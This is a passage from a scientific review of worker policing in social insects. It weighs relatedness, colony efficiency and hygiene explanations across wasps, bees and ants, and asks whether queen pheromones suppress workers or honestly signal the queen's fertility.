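Workers' sons also made up a larger share of the males in small cells (57 per cent) than in large cells (10 per cent), where the colony also rears young queens. The queen may guard the large cells more closely, or workers may avoid laying where their sons would displace sisters. The British study had not controlled for cell type or colony stage, so a chance difference in either could have produced its result.

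The Danish sample was small as well, with only three singly mated queens. Bonckaert and colleagues calculate that they had a 96 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the British one (0.82), but they could have missed a weaker one. Pooling the two studies gave 20 colonies and a rank correlation of −0.02 between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. The two populations may really differ, but the case that policing depends on how many times the queen has mated now looks weak.

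This failure does not refute the relatedness hypothesis, because workers may be unable to tell how many fathers their colony has. Bonckaert and colleagues analysed the waxy hydrocarbons on workers' bodies, which insects use to recognise each other, and found that these were not more varied in colonies with more fathers. If workers lack this information, selection can only adjust policing to the average colony in the population.

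That average does not favour policing in Denmark, where the effective number of fathers was 1.46. Yet workers laid an estimated 61 to 74 per cent of male eggs and mothered only 33 per cent of adult males, so the queen or the workers must have removed many of the workers' eggs. The estimated share removed was highest in young nests. This fits the efficiency hypothesis, because egg-laying by workers early on would slow the growth of the workforce, and the colony could then rear fewer young queens and males later. The estimate assumes that laying workers produce eggs at the same rate at every stage. If they lay more slowly in young nests, policing may not have declined as nests aged.

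### Policing where queens mate once or twice

The European hornet is a clearer exception to the relatedness hypothesis. Its queens have 1.11 effective mates, so a worker loses 0.10 in relatedness each time a brother replaces a nephew. Workers still eat each other's eggs, and geneticists found no workers' sons among 176 assignable males from 14 colonies. By Hamilton's rule, policing would have to raise the colony's output by about 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of males it replaced. No one has shown that this small rise happens. Workers might also eat eggs to make the brood more female. They are less likely to do so to make room for their own eggs, since their sons apparently do not survive.

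Wenseleers and colleagues studied the red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) because its colonies are small for a *Vespula* species, which suggested that its queens might mate with fewer males. They found a low average of 1.50 effective mates per queen. At that number, relatedness theory predicts weaker policing by workers and a larger role for the queen. In two colonies they filmed, 9 of 28 worker-laid eggs survived for a day, compared with 199 of 204 queen-laid eggs. The queens had eaten 11 of the 19 missing worker-laid eggs. In the common wasp, by contrast, workers do all the policing, and none of 120 worker-laid eggs survived for a day in a transfer experiment.

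This matches the prediction, but colony size could also explain it. The red wasp colonies had an average of 57 workers, few enough for one queen to watch, while common wasp colonies have thousands. The common wasp also doesn't fit well as an example of policing for closer relatives, because workers are more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons only when a colony has more than two effective fathers, and the common wasp has 1.9.

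The two filmed red wasp colonies allow a rough comparison. Workers ate 4 of 15 worker-laid eggs in the colony with 3.03 effective fathers, enough to favour policing, and 4 of 13 in the colony with 1.72. Relatedness also did not predict the share of males that were workers' sons across the 13 colonies with genetic data. As in the Saxon wasp, there is no sign that workers adjust their policing to the number of fathers in their own colony.

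In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers destroy a larger share of worker-laid eggs as their colony grows, although relatedness stays the same. Queens mate once, and their colonies grow from a few workers to more than a thousand. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave eggs to workers from 15 colonies at three stages of growth. A median of 90 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours in colonies of 60 to 80 workers, but none survived in colonies of more than 1,000.

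Neither hypothesis in its simplest form predicts that workers would tolerate other workers' eggs in small, young colonies but destroy them in larger ones. Relatedness cannot explain this change, or why workers with a single father police at all. The productivity hypothesis predicts more policing in small colonies, where laying should do the most harm because each worker's labour matters more. Moore and Liebig suggest that the harm is so great that workers in young colonies have no reason to lay, which makes policing unnecessary. They found no developed ovaries in these workers, but this evidence was unpublished.

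Workers in a young colony may also be unable to tell worker-laid eggs from the queen's reliably. A young queen's eggs have nearly the same surface chemicals as worker-laid eggs, so strict policing would endanger them too. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition*, a later study of *Camponotus floridanus*, shows that experience affects which eggs workers accept. After nine weeks with worker-laid eggs, groups of workers from established colonies left 77 per cent of such eggs alive, up from 4 per cent at the start. Groups kept with queen-laid eggs left only 24 per cent of worker-laid eggs alive. Workers in a young colony might similarly learn to accept worker-like eggs because their queen lays them.

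### Are police workers removing dead eggs?

Pirk and colleagues (2004) suggested a simpler explanation, that workers remove worker-laid honeybee eggs as a form of hygiene, because they found these eggs less viable than queen-laid ones. The difference in viability is uncertain, since Ratnieks and Visscher had found none in 1989. Beekman and Oldroyd (2005), in *Honeybee workers use cues other than egg viability for policing*, also found the two kinds equally viable. They showed that workers do not remove dead eggs if the queen laid them, which is hard to reconcile with hygiene.

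That experiment may not rule out one version of the hygiene hypothesis, in which workers might have evolved to treat an egg's maternal origin as a rough sign of whether it will hatch. This would make sense only if most worker-laid eggs failed, but in the common wasp most of them hatch. When Helanterä and colleagues incubated about 1,000 eggs of each kind, 68 per cent of the worker-laid eggs hatched, compared with 82 per cent of the queen-laid eggs. The fungus on combs from queenless colonies may have caused much of the difference.

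To see how many workers' sons would survive if nestmates ate only dead eggs, Helanterä and colleagues started with a colony of 2,042 workers. If 1.04 per cent of them lay, there are about 21 layers. At 1.06 eggs each, they produce about 23 eggs a day, beside the queen's 161. Half of the queen's eggs are male, so workers lay about 22 per cent of the male eggs. Adjusting for the two hatching rates gives

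(0.217 × 0.68)/(0.217 × 0.68 + 0.783 × 0.82) = 0.19

or 18.6 per cent before rounding. Among 171 males, about 32 should then have been workers' sons, but geneticists found none. Even at the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range, 9.4 per cent, there should have been 16. Low viability cannot explain why so few workers lay, either. Worker-laid eggs hatch 83 per cent as often as the queen's, and the model of acquiescence requires their relative survival to fall below 10 per cent in this species.

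### Police workers that lay eggs themselves

Policing can also be selfish. In the tree wasp (*Dolichovespula sylvestris*), colonies have about 1.15 effective fathers, so a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.34. Replacing him with a brother (0.25) would lower her relatedness to the male being reared by 0.09, but replacing him with her own son (0.5) would raise it by 0.16. Empty cells are scarce, and eating an egg frees one for her own.

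Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each. Within 16 hours of the start of each trial, 91 per cent of worker-laid eggs had disappeared, while 96 per cent of queen-laid eggs remained. With colonies weighted equally, queens and workers each did about half of the egg-eating. Workers also attacked nestmates during 54 of 299 attempts to lay and stopped 43 of them.

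Five of the attacking workers had just laid an egg. Wenseleers and colleagues suggested that such "corrupt" policing might be common in this species, but five attacks are weak evidence. The attacks were on laying workers, and no one knew whether the workers that ate eggs were also layers. Dissecting the egg-eaters would be a better test.

A selfish worker who cannot tell the sex of an egg does better to eat only worker-laid eggs than to eat the queen's as well. Although a brother is worth less to her than a nephew, about 62 per cent of the queen's eggs in these colonies are female, and her relatedness to a sister is 0.68. Her average relatedness to a queen-laid egg is about 0.52, slightly higher than to a son, even before allowing for the higher reproductive value of females.

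### Which benefit fits each species?

| Species | Effective fathers | Benefit to police workers that best fits the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 10 | closer relatives | higher output could add to the benefit |
| Common wasp | 1.9 | higher output or more females | indirect: hygiene fails and relatedness gives no gain |
| European hornet | 1.11 | higher output or more females | no test separates the two |
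| Saxon wasp | 1.46 (Denmark) | higher output | laying rates at each stage are assumed |
| Red wasp | 1.50 | unclear, perhaps room for own eggs | only two colonies filmed |
| Tree wasp | 1.15 | room for own eggs | five observed attacks |
| *Camponotus floridanus* | 1 | probably higher output | no measurement of output |

The honeybee is the only species in this table in which relatedness to males is enough to favour policing by workers. Queens always gain in relatedness from policing, so relatedness explains why they eat eggs in the red wasp and the tree wasp, even without any rise in colony output.

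## Does relatedness predict whose sons are reared, in ants and other groups?

Testing whether relatedness usually decides whose sons a colony rears requires comparing many species. Two surveys of ants, bees and wasps did this and reached opposite conclusions. In 2004 Hammond and Keller found no sign that relatedness predicted male parentage. In 2006 Wenseleers and Ratnieks, who surveyed nearly twice as many species, found that it did.

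### The two surveys

If relatedness decides the matter, workers' sons should be common where workers are closer to other workers' sons than to the queen's, and rare where they are closer to the queen's. A worker is half as related to any female's son as to the female herself, so the difference between the two is

(relatedness to other workers − relatedness to queens)/2

In a colony with one queen, the formula gives 0.125 with one father, 0 with two and −0.10 with ten. It also covers colonies with several related queens, which occur in many ant species.

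Hammond and Keller compared 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). Workers' sons made up from 0 to 85 per cent of males, but less than 10 per cent in 72 per cent of species. In 30 of the 43 species where workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, workers' sons still made up less than 10 per cent of males. After a correction for shared ancestry, relatedness had no significant effect (p = 0.13), and the trend was towards fewer workers' sons where theory predicts more.

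Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a survey of 109 species in the *American Naturalist* in 2006, with data on male parentage for 90 species and on policing for 48. Ratnieks gives the main results in his lecture slides. Workers' sons averaged 14 per cent of males in the 75 species whose workers are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, but only 0.14 per cent in the 15 species where the reverse is true. Worker policing occurred in all seven species with data in which workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and in seven of the 34 in which they are not. Queen policing showed the opposite pattern, occurring in none of the four species with data in the first group and about nine in ten of those in the second.

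The p-value in the slides for worker policing is 0.00015, which is the chance that all seven species would police if the 14 policing species were distributed at random among the 41. The calculation treats each species as independent evidence, but three of the policing species that Ratnieks lists are honeybees, which probably inherited both policing and multiple mating from one ancestor. Wenseleers and Ratnieks report that the results for both policing and parentage remain highly significant after a correction for ancestry.

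### Why the answers differ

The species that matter most are those whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. The larger survey had 15 of these among its 90 species, while Hammond and Keller's had at most seven among 50.

Hammond and Keller also analysed relatedness in two ways, each with a weakness. One test compared species above zero with species below it. This is the right comparison in theory, because a policing worker's interest switches at zero. But related species tend to fall on the same side, so the 50 species gave only three independent comparisons. The test is therefore almost uninformative, since the average difference would have had to be about 14 times as large to be significant with so few comparisons.

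The other test used the exact value of the difference and had much more data. Hammond and Keller calculated that it had more than a 75 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. But it tested for a straight-line trend, in which a change from 0.02 to 0.12 matters as much as a change from −0.05 to +0.05. In most of the 50 species the difference was above zero, where workers gain nothing in relatedness by policing, whatever the exact value. Variation among those species can hide a real drop at zero.

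Hammond and Keller checked what slope a perfect rule would produce, with no workers' sons below zero and only workers' sons above it. The slope would have been steep and highly significant. Their data are incompatible with that rule, since even the upper 95 per cent confidence limit of their estimate is only about an eighth as steep. But the later survey doesn't support a perfect rule either, because an average of 14 per cent is far below 100.

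The scale also matters, because Hammond and Keller used the logarithm of the percentage of workers' sons, which gives a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent the same weight as a rise from 10 to 100. Species with very few workers' sons therefore have a strong influence on the result, although small samples measure them least accurately. An ordinary average, such as the 14 per cent, depends instead on the few species in which workers' sons are common. An extreme case is *Bombus wilmattae*, a Mexican and Central American bumblebee with about 1.2 effective fathers per colony. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* (2011) assigned 83 per cent of its males to workers, though from only five colonies.

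Neither survey could control for every difference between species. Bonckaert and colleagues point out that groups whose queens mate many times may differ from the rest in many other ways, and correcting for ancestry does not remove this problem. Hammond and Keller tested colony size, an obvious possible confounder, and found no link between it and male parentage (p = 0.30).

### A large effect on the average, with most variation unexplained

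The two surveys' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In an invented example, 75 species have workers that are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Workers produce 1 per cent of males in 70 per cent of these species and 44 per cent of males in the rest. These figures give the published average of 14 per cent and fit Hammond and Keller's finding that workers produce less than 10 per cent of males in most such species. The average would be 100 times as high as in the other 15 species, yet the difference between the two groups would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in male parentage.

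Relatedness is therefore a good predictor only when it favours the queen's sons, since nearly all the males in those species are hers. Where it favours workers' sons, the proportion of males that are workers' sons may be anything from practically none to most. Ratnieks and Wenseleers defend the relatedness hypothesis but accept that much of the variation remains unexplained.

Queen policing could explain some of the shortage of workers' sons, but Hammond and Keller doubted that queens were generally responsible. Large colonies are harder for one queen to control, so workers' sons should be more common there if queens were responsible, but Hammond and Keller found that they were not. The later survey found queen policing in most species where workers had no relatedness reason to police, but this doesn't show how much it reduces the number of workers' sons. Queen policing probably accounts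 for the shortage in some species with small colonies.

Hammond and Keller's own explanation was the efficiency hypothesis, with worker laying reducing colony productivity by different amounts in different species. They had no measurements of this loss. Their indirect evidence was that closely related species had similar male parentage and might also have similar losses, but closely related species are alike in most traits.

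Stingless bees provide a stronger case, because most of their colonies have one queen who mated once. Workers should therefore favour each other's sons in nearly all of these species. Yet *Queens not workers produce the males in the stingless bee* (2003) reports that the queen produced the males in *Schwarziana quadripunctata*. *Conflict over male parentage in stingless bees* (2004) reports that workers often reproduce in the genus *Melipona* but seldom or never in *Plebeia* or in Australian species. It suggests that worker laying does a *Melipona* colony little harm, because many of the queen-laid eggs that workers replace would have become surplus queens. Differences in how much worker laying harms the colony might explain this contrast, which differences in relatedness cannot.

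### Ants whose colonies differ in relatedness

In some ants, colonies of the same species differ in how many queens they have or how many males those queens mated with. Comparing such colonies avoids most of the problems of comparing species. Hammond and Keller list four ants in which male parentage contradicted the relatedness hypothesis: *Leptothorax acervorum*, *Lasius niger*, *Formica exsecta* and *Myrmica tahoensis*. They found support for it only in the Saxon wasp, and Bonckaert and colleagues did not get the same result when they repeated that test in Denmark.

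In the most detailed ant study, *Male parentage does not vary with colony kin structure*, Hammond, Bruford and Bourke (2003) collected 22 colonies of *L. acervorum* from a forest in Norfolk, England, and traced the parentage of both male eggs and adult males. Thirteen of the colonies had one queen and nine had several.

| | One queen | Several queens |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's relatedness to other workers | 0.71 | 0.28 |
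| Worker's relatedness to queens | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Predicted share of workers' sons | high | intermediate |
| Workers' sons among male eggs | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Workers' sons among adult males | 2.3% | 4.6% |

Based on relatedness, workers in the colonies with one queen should have strongly favoured workers' sons over queens' sons, while workers in the colonies with several queens should have had no preference. The share of males that were workers' sons was low in both kinds of colony and did not differ significantly between them.

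Workers' sons were already rare among the eggs, so Hammond and colleagues concluded that the workers were restraining themselves and that policing was rare or absent. Only 14 of the 538 males were workers' sons, too few to compare survival from egg to adult. The egg sample may also have missed some policing, because older eggs contain more cells and may be easier to genotype, while police in other species usually eat eggs soon after a worker lays them. Still, earlier observers had seen little aggression between queens and workers in this ant, and none directed specifically at egg-laying workers.

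In a small colony, workers can refrain from laying even without policing. In the model of acquiescence, the first worker to lay loses more than she gains when the number of workers divided by q is less than 1 + 4r. Here q is again the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. At a relatedness of 0.71 the limit is 3.84, so in a colony of 100 workers the queen would have to lay more than 26 times as many male eggs as one laying worker. If each laying worker harmed the colony as much as the loss of three workers, nine times as many would be enough. Hammond and colleagues also favour a cost to the colony as the explanation, though they say such costs are hard to measure.

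### How sex ratios change the prediction

In the Norfolk population, colonies with one queen rear mostly females and colonies with several rear mostly males. A worker in a single-queen colony who replaces a queen-laid egg with her own is therefore likely to displace a sister who would have become a queen, rather than a brother. Hammond and colleagues modelled how this affects what the worker gains.

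If a population rears R females for each male, a male mates on average R times as often as a female. A sister is then worth 0.75 to a worker, her own son 0.5R, and a full sister's son 0.375R. A worker gains by replacing a sister with her own son only if R is above 1.5, and her nestmates gain by tolerating this only if R is above 2. When R is below 1.5, workers in a colony with a single, once-mated queen should refrain from laying, although they should lay according to the usual comparison of sons with brothers.

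If colonies with several queens are common enough to set the population's sex ratio, R equals a worker's relatedness to sisters divided by her relatedness to brothers in those colonies. The median ratio in Norfolk was 2, so workers in single-queen colonies should still have laid eggs, and their nestmates should have been indifferent to this. Accounting for the sex ratio therefore reduces the conflict with theory but does not remove it.

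The model with split sex ratios may explain more in *Myrmica* ants. Hammond and colleagues cite two studies that found more sons of workers in colonies specialising in males than in colonies specialising in females. Workers in the male-producing colonies are usually less closely related to each other, so a simple comparison of relatedness predicts the opposite. The model can produce this pattern under some conditions.

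In *F. exsecta*, workers may destroy males to rear more females. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) showed in a model that this conflict over the sex ratio can also favour suppressing workers' sons, because a colony loses less by removing a male as an egg than as a larva. Workers' sons could then be rare even where workers are more closely related to them than to brothers.

### Workers that respond to relatedness in one decision but not another

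Colonies of *L. acervorum*, *F. exsecta* and *M. tahoensis* adjust their sex ratios to relatedness as theory predicts. Their workers must therefore respond to something that varies with relatedness, such as the mixture of odours in the nest. A lack of information could explain why Saxon wasp workers did not adjust their policing to the number of fathers, but that explanation is much less convincing for these three ants.

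The difference may lie in how much workers gain. When workers share one father, a worker is more related to a sister than to a brother by 0.5, but more related to a nephew than to a brother by only 0.125. If the population rears equal numbers of each sex, a worker therefore gains four times as much from replacing a brother with a sister as from replacing him with a nephew. Workers can also change the sex ratio without giving up work to lay eggs. A modest loss from laying could therefore cancel the benefit of rearing nephews but leave most of the benefit of rearing sisters. Kin selection would then still shape these colonies, even though relatedness does not predict whose sons they rear.

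The fungus-growing ants show a similar contrast. They share a single ancestor, and some later branches evolved queens that always mate with several males (Villesen, Murakami and colleagues, 2002, *Identifying the transition between single and multiple mating of queens*). Dijkstra and Boomsma (2008), in *Sex allocation in fungus-growing ants*, measured sex ratios in 190 colonies of six species. As relatedness predicts, the bias towards females was stronger in the four species whose queens mate once than in the two leafcutter species whose queens mate several times.

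Male parentage does not show the contrast that relatedness predicts. Citing a 2003 survey by Palle Villesen and Jacobus Boomsma, Ratnieks and Wenseleers name the lower attines (the earlier branches of the group) as an example of species with singly mated queens and little or no worker reproduction. Workers in these species should favour each other's sons, so relatedness among workers cannot explain why those sons are so rare.

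### Recent studies of single species

No later survey of male parentage seems to have replaced these two, and recent ant studies mostly add one species at a time. Some of their results fit poorly with the predictions from relatedness. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* (2020) examined males from two Australian colonies, both with a queen. In one, all 20 males were the queen's sons. In the other, 12 of 18 were workers' sons, although the workers had four fathers. If the four had equal shares, a worker's average relatedness would be 0.19 to a nephew and 0.25 to a brother, so workers should have policed. However, this is only one colony, and if one male fathered most of its workers, the effective number of fathers could be below two.

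Surveys of ant colonies can also miss workers' sons. Some colonies spread over several nests for part of the year, and the queen lives in only one of them. In *Ant workers produce males in queenless parts of multi-nest colonies*, Giehr, Senninger and colleagues (2020) found that *Temnothorax crassispinus* workers reproduce in the nests without a queen, and that workers readily accepted the worker-produced larvae when the parts of the colony reunited. A survey that sampled only nests with a queen would miss males reared in the other nests and could overstate her share of reproduction.

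### Few workers' sons but no demonstrated policing

Dijkstra (2010), in a study of leafcutter ants, notes that worker policing occurs in many bees, wasps and ants whose queens mate once, as well as in those whose queens mate more than once. Ratnieks lists four ants in which workers police, including *Formica fusca*. Heikki Helanterä and Lotta Sundström, who have studied *F. fusca*, looked at nine *Formica* species and found that many workers in some of them could lay eggs. A shortage of workers' sons in this genus therefore need not mean that workers rarely try to produce them.

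For other species the evidence for policing is missing.

| Species or group | Workers' sons | Evidence on policing |
|---|---|---|
| *Leptothorax acervorum* | 2–5% of males | few worker-laid eggs to police, little aggression |
| *L. unifasciatus* and *L. nylanderi* | few | none demonstrated |
| Lower attine ants | few or none | unclear whether egg-eating occurs |
| *Plebeia* stingless bees | seldom or never | Hammond and Keller called for behavioural tests |

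Two histories could explain these rows. Workers may never have gained much from laying because it harmed the colony too much. Or policing may have made laying unprofitable long ago, and workers now lay so rarely that observers hardly ever see an egg destroyed. The egg-transfer experiment used on honeybees could help distinguish them. If nestmates or the queen destroyed worker-laid eggs much faster than queen-laid ones, enforcement could explain the restraint. If both kinds survived equally well, harm to the colony would be the better explanation, unless policing had weakened after workers stopped laying.

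## Do queen pheromones suppress workers or inform them?

Where few workers lay and no one has seen nestmates eat the workers' eggs, the queen's scent may keep workers' ovaries inactive. In several ants, bees and wasps, workers develop fewer eggs when researchers expose them to chemicals from a fertile queen. These chemicals are called queen pheromones. A pheromone is a substance that one animal releases and that changes another's behaviour or physiology.

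Biologists have two explanations for why workers stop laying eggs when they detect the queen's pheromone. Under the queen control hypothesis, the pheromone suppresses laying directly, so workers rear the queen's sons even when they would pass on more genes by laying. This would be a form of enforcement that doesn't require eating workers' eggs. Under the queen signal hypothesis, the pheromone is reliable evidence that the queen is fertile, and workers stop laying because they pass on more genes by not laying when she is present.

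### The argument against chemical control

Until the 1990s, most biologists assumed that queen pheromones suppress workers, according to Villalta, Abril and colleagues (2018) in *Queen Control or Queen Signal in Ants*. Keller and Nonacs (1993), in *The role of queen pheromones in social insects*, explained that biologists based this view on two observations. A queen can bully a few workers but not thousands, and queens' chemicals clearly affect workers, so biologists had concluded that pheromones replaced force as colonies grew.

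Keller and Nonacs objected that no one had conclusively shown that queens control workers with pheromones, and that evolution should undo such control. If a pheromone lowers workers' inclusive fitness, a gene that makes workers insensitive to it will spread. Selection will then favour queens with a stronger or different pheromone, then workers that resist the new one, and this arms race will reduce the colony's output. If workers instead benefit from responding to the pheromone, selection will not favour resistance, and the arms race will not start.

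Some insects manipulate others with false scents, as when slave-making ants copy their hosts' scent to enter the nest. Heinze and d'Ettorre (2009), in *Honest and dishonest communication in social Hymenoptera*, point out that such parasites are rare enough to stay ahead of their hosts in an arms race. A colony's own queen lacks this advantage, because workers live with a queen in every generation and would be under constant selection to resist her.

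The strength of that selection would depend on policing. With the honeybee values used earlier, the first worker to ignore the pheromone would gain far more than she lost if there were no policing, but only about two-thirds of what she lost if policing were 99.9 per cent effective. Pheromonal control would therefore be very unstable in a large colony without policing, and strict enough policing would make it unnecessary.

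Keller and Nonacs also proposed a third term, "pheromonal queen effect", for cases in which no one knows how the response changes workers' inclusive fitness. Most later experiments fall into this category, because researchers counted the eggs in workers' ovaries but did not measure how many relatives the workers helped to rear. The rise in worker egg-laying after a colony loses its queen does not distinguish suppression from signalling, because the pheromone's effect would end in either case.

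### Predictions that differ

Heinze and d'Ettorre checked the first three predictions in the table, which come from Keller and Nonacs, and looked for signs of an arms race. The last row follows from the same reasoning.

| Observation | Expected under control | Expected under signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scent and the queen's fertility | no link needed | close link | usually linked, less clearly in the honeybee |
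| Unmated females that lay | inhibit workers as much as mated queens do | inhibit workers less | their scents are often similar |
| Several fertile queens | fewer workers lay, because the dose is higher | no effect of dose alone | few data, and policing predicts the same |
| Change over evolutionary time | rapid | slow | mostly slow, with exceptions |
| Workers' use of the scent | passive | workers use it in their own decisions | workers kill queens with little pheromone |

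The second row seems to favour control. An unmated female can produce only males, so workers have less reason to give up their own egg-laying for her, yet her scent is often much like a mated queen's. Heinze and d'Ettorre reply that unmated females seldom breed alongside a fertile mated queen. A strong queen scent therefore nearly always comes from a mated female, usually the workers' mother, so workers would gain little by telling the two apart.

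### Experiments with *Lasius* ants

Working with the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*), Holman, Jørgensen and colleagues isolated the first ant pheromone known to regulate worker sterility (*Identification of an ant queen pheromone regulating worker sterility*, 2010). The pheromone, 3-methylhentriacontane (3-MeC31), is a waxy hydrocarbon with a chain of 31 carbon atoms and a small side branch on the third. It makes up most of the chemical profile of queens and their eggs, and workers are less aggressive towards objects that carry it.

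Holman, Lanfear and d'Ettorre (2013), in *The evolution of queen pheromones in the ant genus Lasius*, then tested the compound on a distant relative, *L. flavus*. They split workers from each of six wild colonies into three groups of 50 and gave each group the tip of a glass pipette as a model queen. Every day for 30 days, they coated the glass with 3-MeC31 in a solvent, the solvent alone, or an unbranched hydrocarbon of the same length that is also common on queens. They then dissected 540 workers without knowing which treatment each had received.

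Workers exposed to 3-MeC31 had an average of 0.3 eggs in their ovaries, compared with 1.1 for the solvent and 0.97 for the unbranched hydrocarbon. The unbranched hydrocarbon was a strong control because it also becomes more abundant as queens mature. It did not inhibit workers, which shows that they do not respond to just any wax found on a queen.

The amount of pheromone also tracks the queen's fertility. In *L. flavus*, its share of the queen's hydrocarbons rose during the first 67 days after mating and was very high in mature queens, which laid 50 to 100 eggs a day. In *L. niger*, queens produced less of it after researchers challenged their immune systems. Holman (2010), in *Queen pheromones: the chemical crown governing insect social life*, adds that *L. niger* workers are more likely to kill surplus queens that carry little of it. These killings are hard to reconcile with the idea that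 queens use the pheromone to control workers, because the killed queens gain nothing. But workers may be responding to some other trait of weak queens.

### Slow change or an arms race?

Holman and colleagues also compared queens and workers in 11 *Lasius* species. The 3-methylalkanes, the family that includes 3-MeC31, were more abundant on queens in all 11. Every other hydrocarbon family had switched castes, appeared or disappeared between two and five times. Among the nine species with genetic data, queens of closely related species had similar proportions of each family (r = 0.59), but workers showed no significant pattern. Queens' hydrocarbons therefore seem to have changed more slowly than workers', which is the opposite of what an arms race should produce.

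The pattern among queens disappears when individual compounds are compared instead of families (r = 0.009). Holman and colleagues thought families might be the right unit because two other ant species respond similarly to compounds that differ only in length. But Holman, Hanley and Millar (2016) tested four 3-methylalkanes in *Highly specific responses to queen pheromone in three Lasius ant species*, and only 3-MeC31 clearly inhibited workers. Queens of some other *Lasius* species carry mainly shorter or longer versions. The family can therefore be conserved even if the signal differs between species, although the response of all three tested species to 3-MeC31 is some evidence of conservation.

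In *Conserved class of queen pheromones stops social insect workers from reproducing*, Van Oystaeyen and colleagues (2014) identified sterility-inducing hydrocarbons in a wasp, a bumblebee and a desert ant. They also compiled data on compounds associated with fertility in 64 species of social insects, and found similar hydrocarbons across at least three independent origins of eusociality. They inferred that queen pheromones evolved from fertility signals in a solitary ancestor that lived about 145 million years ago.

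If that is right, the scent existed before there were workers to control. Queens could still have exaggerated it later to exploit workers' response, so this origin does not rule out control today. The survey of 64 species is also correlational. Holman, van Zweden and colleagues counted only seven species in which synthetic queen-like hydrocarbons had affected workers' ovaries (*Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees*, 2017).

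Other evidence suggests that queen signals change faster. In paper wasps, the compounds that distinguish breeders from non-breeders differ even between populations of one species. Heinze and d'Ettorre also describe unpublished work on *Temnothorax* ants, in which workers' ovaries were more developed beside a queen of a distantly related species than beside one of a closely related species. Yet workers rarely laid eggs beside queens of certain parasitic ants, which were even more distantly related. These parasitic queens may actually control the workers, by scent or by force.

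Most biologists now favour the signal hypothesis, but Villalta and colleagues concluded in 2018 that there was still no clear evidence for rejecting the control hypothesis in ants. Their caution is reasonable. The scent's link to fertility and the slow change of some pheromones show that the scent could inform workers, but they don't show that workers gain by responding to it.

### Weaker evidence from bees

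The best-known queen pheromone is the honeybee's, which the queen secretes from glands beside her jaws. One component, 9-ODA, inhibits workers' ovaries and reduces their production of juvenile hormone, which helps regulate reproduction. Workers also spread the secretion through the hive, which would be surprising if it harmed them.

However, 9-ODA performs poorly as an honest measure of fertility. Heinze and d'Ettorre cite Strauss and colleagues (2008), who found that highly fertile mated queens had a lower proportion of 9-ODA in their secretion than virgin queens did, whether or not the virgins laid eggs. The whole mixture also did not distinguish fertile mated queens from fertile unmated ones. Maisonnasse, Alaux and colleagues (2010), in *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication*, note that the secretion does not trigger workers' full response to a live queen,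 which suggests that she produces other active compounds.

Biologists disagree about whether the proposed queen pheromone works at all in bumblebees. Van Oystaeyen and colleagues identified pentacosane, a hydrocarbon with 25 carbon atoms, as a queen pheromone in *Bombus terrestris*. Holman (2014) repeated the test blind in *Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone* and again found that pentacosane reduced ovary development in workers, both large and small, in young and mature colonies.

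Amsalem and colleagues (2015) then tested pentacosane and two similar hydrocarbons on 190 groups of three workers from another species, *B. impatiens*, and found no effect on egg-laying over ten days. In their 2017 reply, Holman and colleagues objected that the groups were unevenly divided among 14 combinations of chemical, dose and worker experience, some with as few as four groups. Worker body size differed between colonies, and workers from each colony were also unevenly spread among the treatments. The low dose was about one ten-thousandth of the amount of hydrocarbons on a live queen.

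Holman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the high dose of pentacosane halved the number of eggs and delayed the first egg by 55 per cent, but only among workers that had spent longer with a live queen. Among the other workers, the high dose of all three hydrocarbons reduced the share with fully active ovaries. No treatment significantly changed the average size of the largest egg cells. The reanalysis, which Holman and colleagues call indecisive, shows that Amsalem and colleagues had not ruled out an effect. But it is weak evidence for one, because the uneven design could distort positive results as easily as negative ones.

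Later work suggests that both sides may have tested too simple an idea. In *Bumble bee queen pheromones are context-dependent*, Orlova and Amsalem (2021) found that a mature queen's surface chemicals inhibited workers only when the workers could also see her and had her offspring with them. None of the three was enough alone. This counts against a single chemical that shuts down workers' ovaries, but it fits the broader idea that workers respond to information. Offspring are good evidence of a fertile queen, and workers that require several kinds of evidence are harder to deceive.

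### Why workers should heed an honest signal

An honest signal of the queen's fertility can explain why nearly all workers refrain from laying only if something else makes laying not worthwhile. Without policing, the model described earlier predicts that a substantial share of workers should lay, even if they all know that their queen is fertile. Heinze and d'Ettorre think that policing makes the difference, and that workers hold back because they risk being attacked, even where they might individually gain from laying.

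The scent can then help workers time their laying. While a fertile queen is present, nestmates are likely to eat a worker's eggs, so a worker that detects her avoids developing ovaries for nothing. A signal can support acquiescence in this way. When the scent disappears, workers can start to lay.

Policing also complicates Keller and Nonacs's distinction. The scent is a signal by their definition, because a worker that responds to it serves her own interests. But restraint may be in her interest only because her nestmates would destroy any eggs she laid, so her restraint can be enforced even if the signal is honest.

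### How workers recognise the queen's eggs

Police workers also need a way to tell which eggs to spare. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, the queen's eggs carry hydrocarbons similar to those on her body, and worker-laid eggs lack most of them. In *Surface hydrocarbons of queen eggs regulate worker reproduction in a social insect*, Endler, Liebig and colleagues (2004) transferred hydrocarbons from queens' bodies to worker-laid eggs, and workers destroyed fewer of the treated eggs. The untreated eggs were viable, so workers were not just removing dead ones. Endler and colleagues concluded that the hydrocarbons on the queen's eggs also signal to workers that a fertile queen is present, which could matter in a large colony where many workers rarely meet her.

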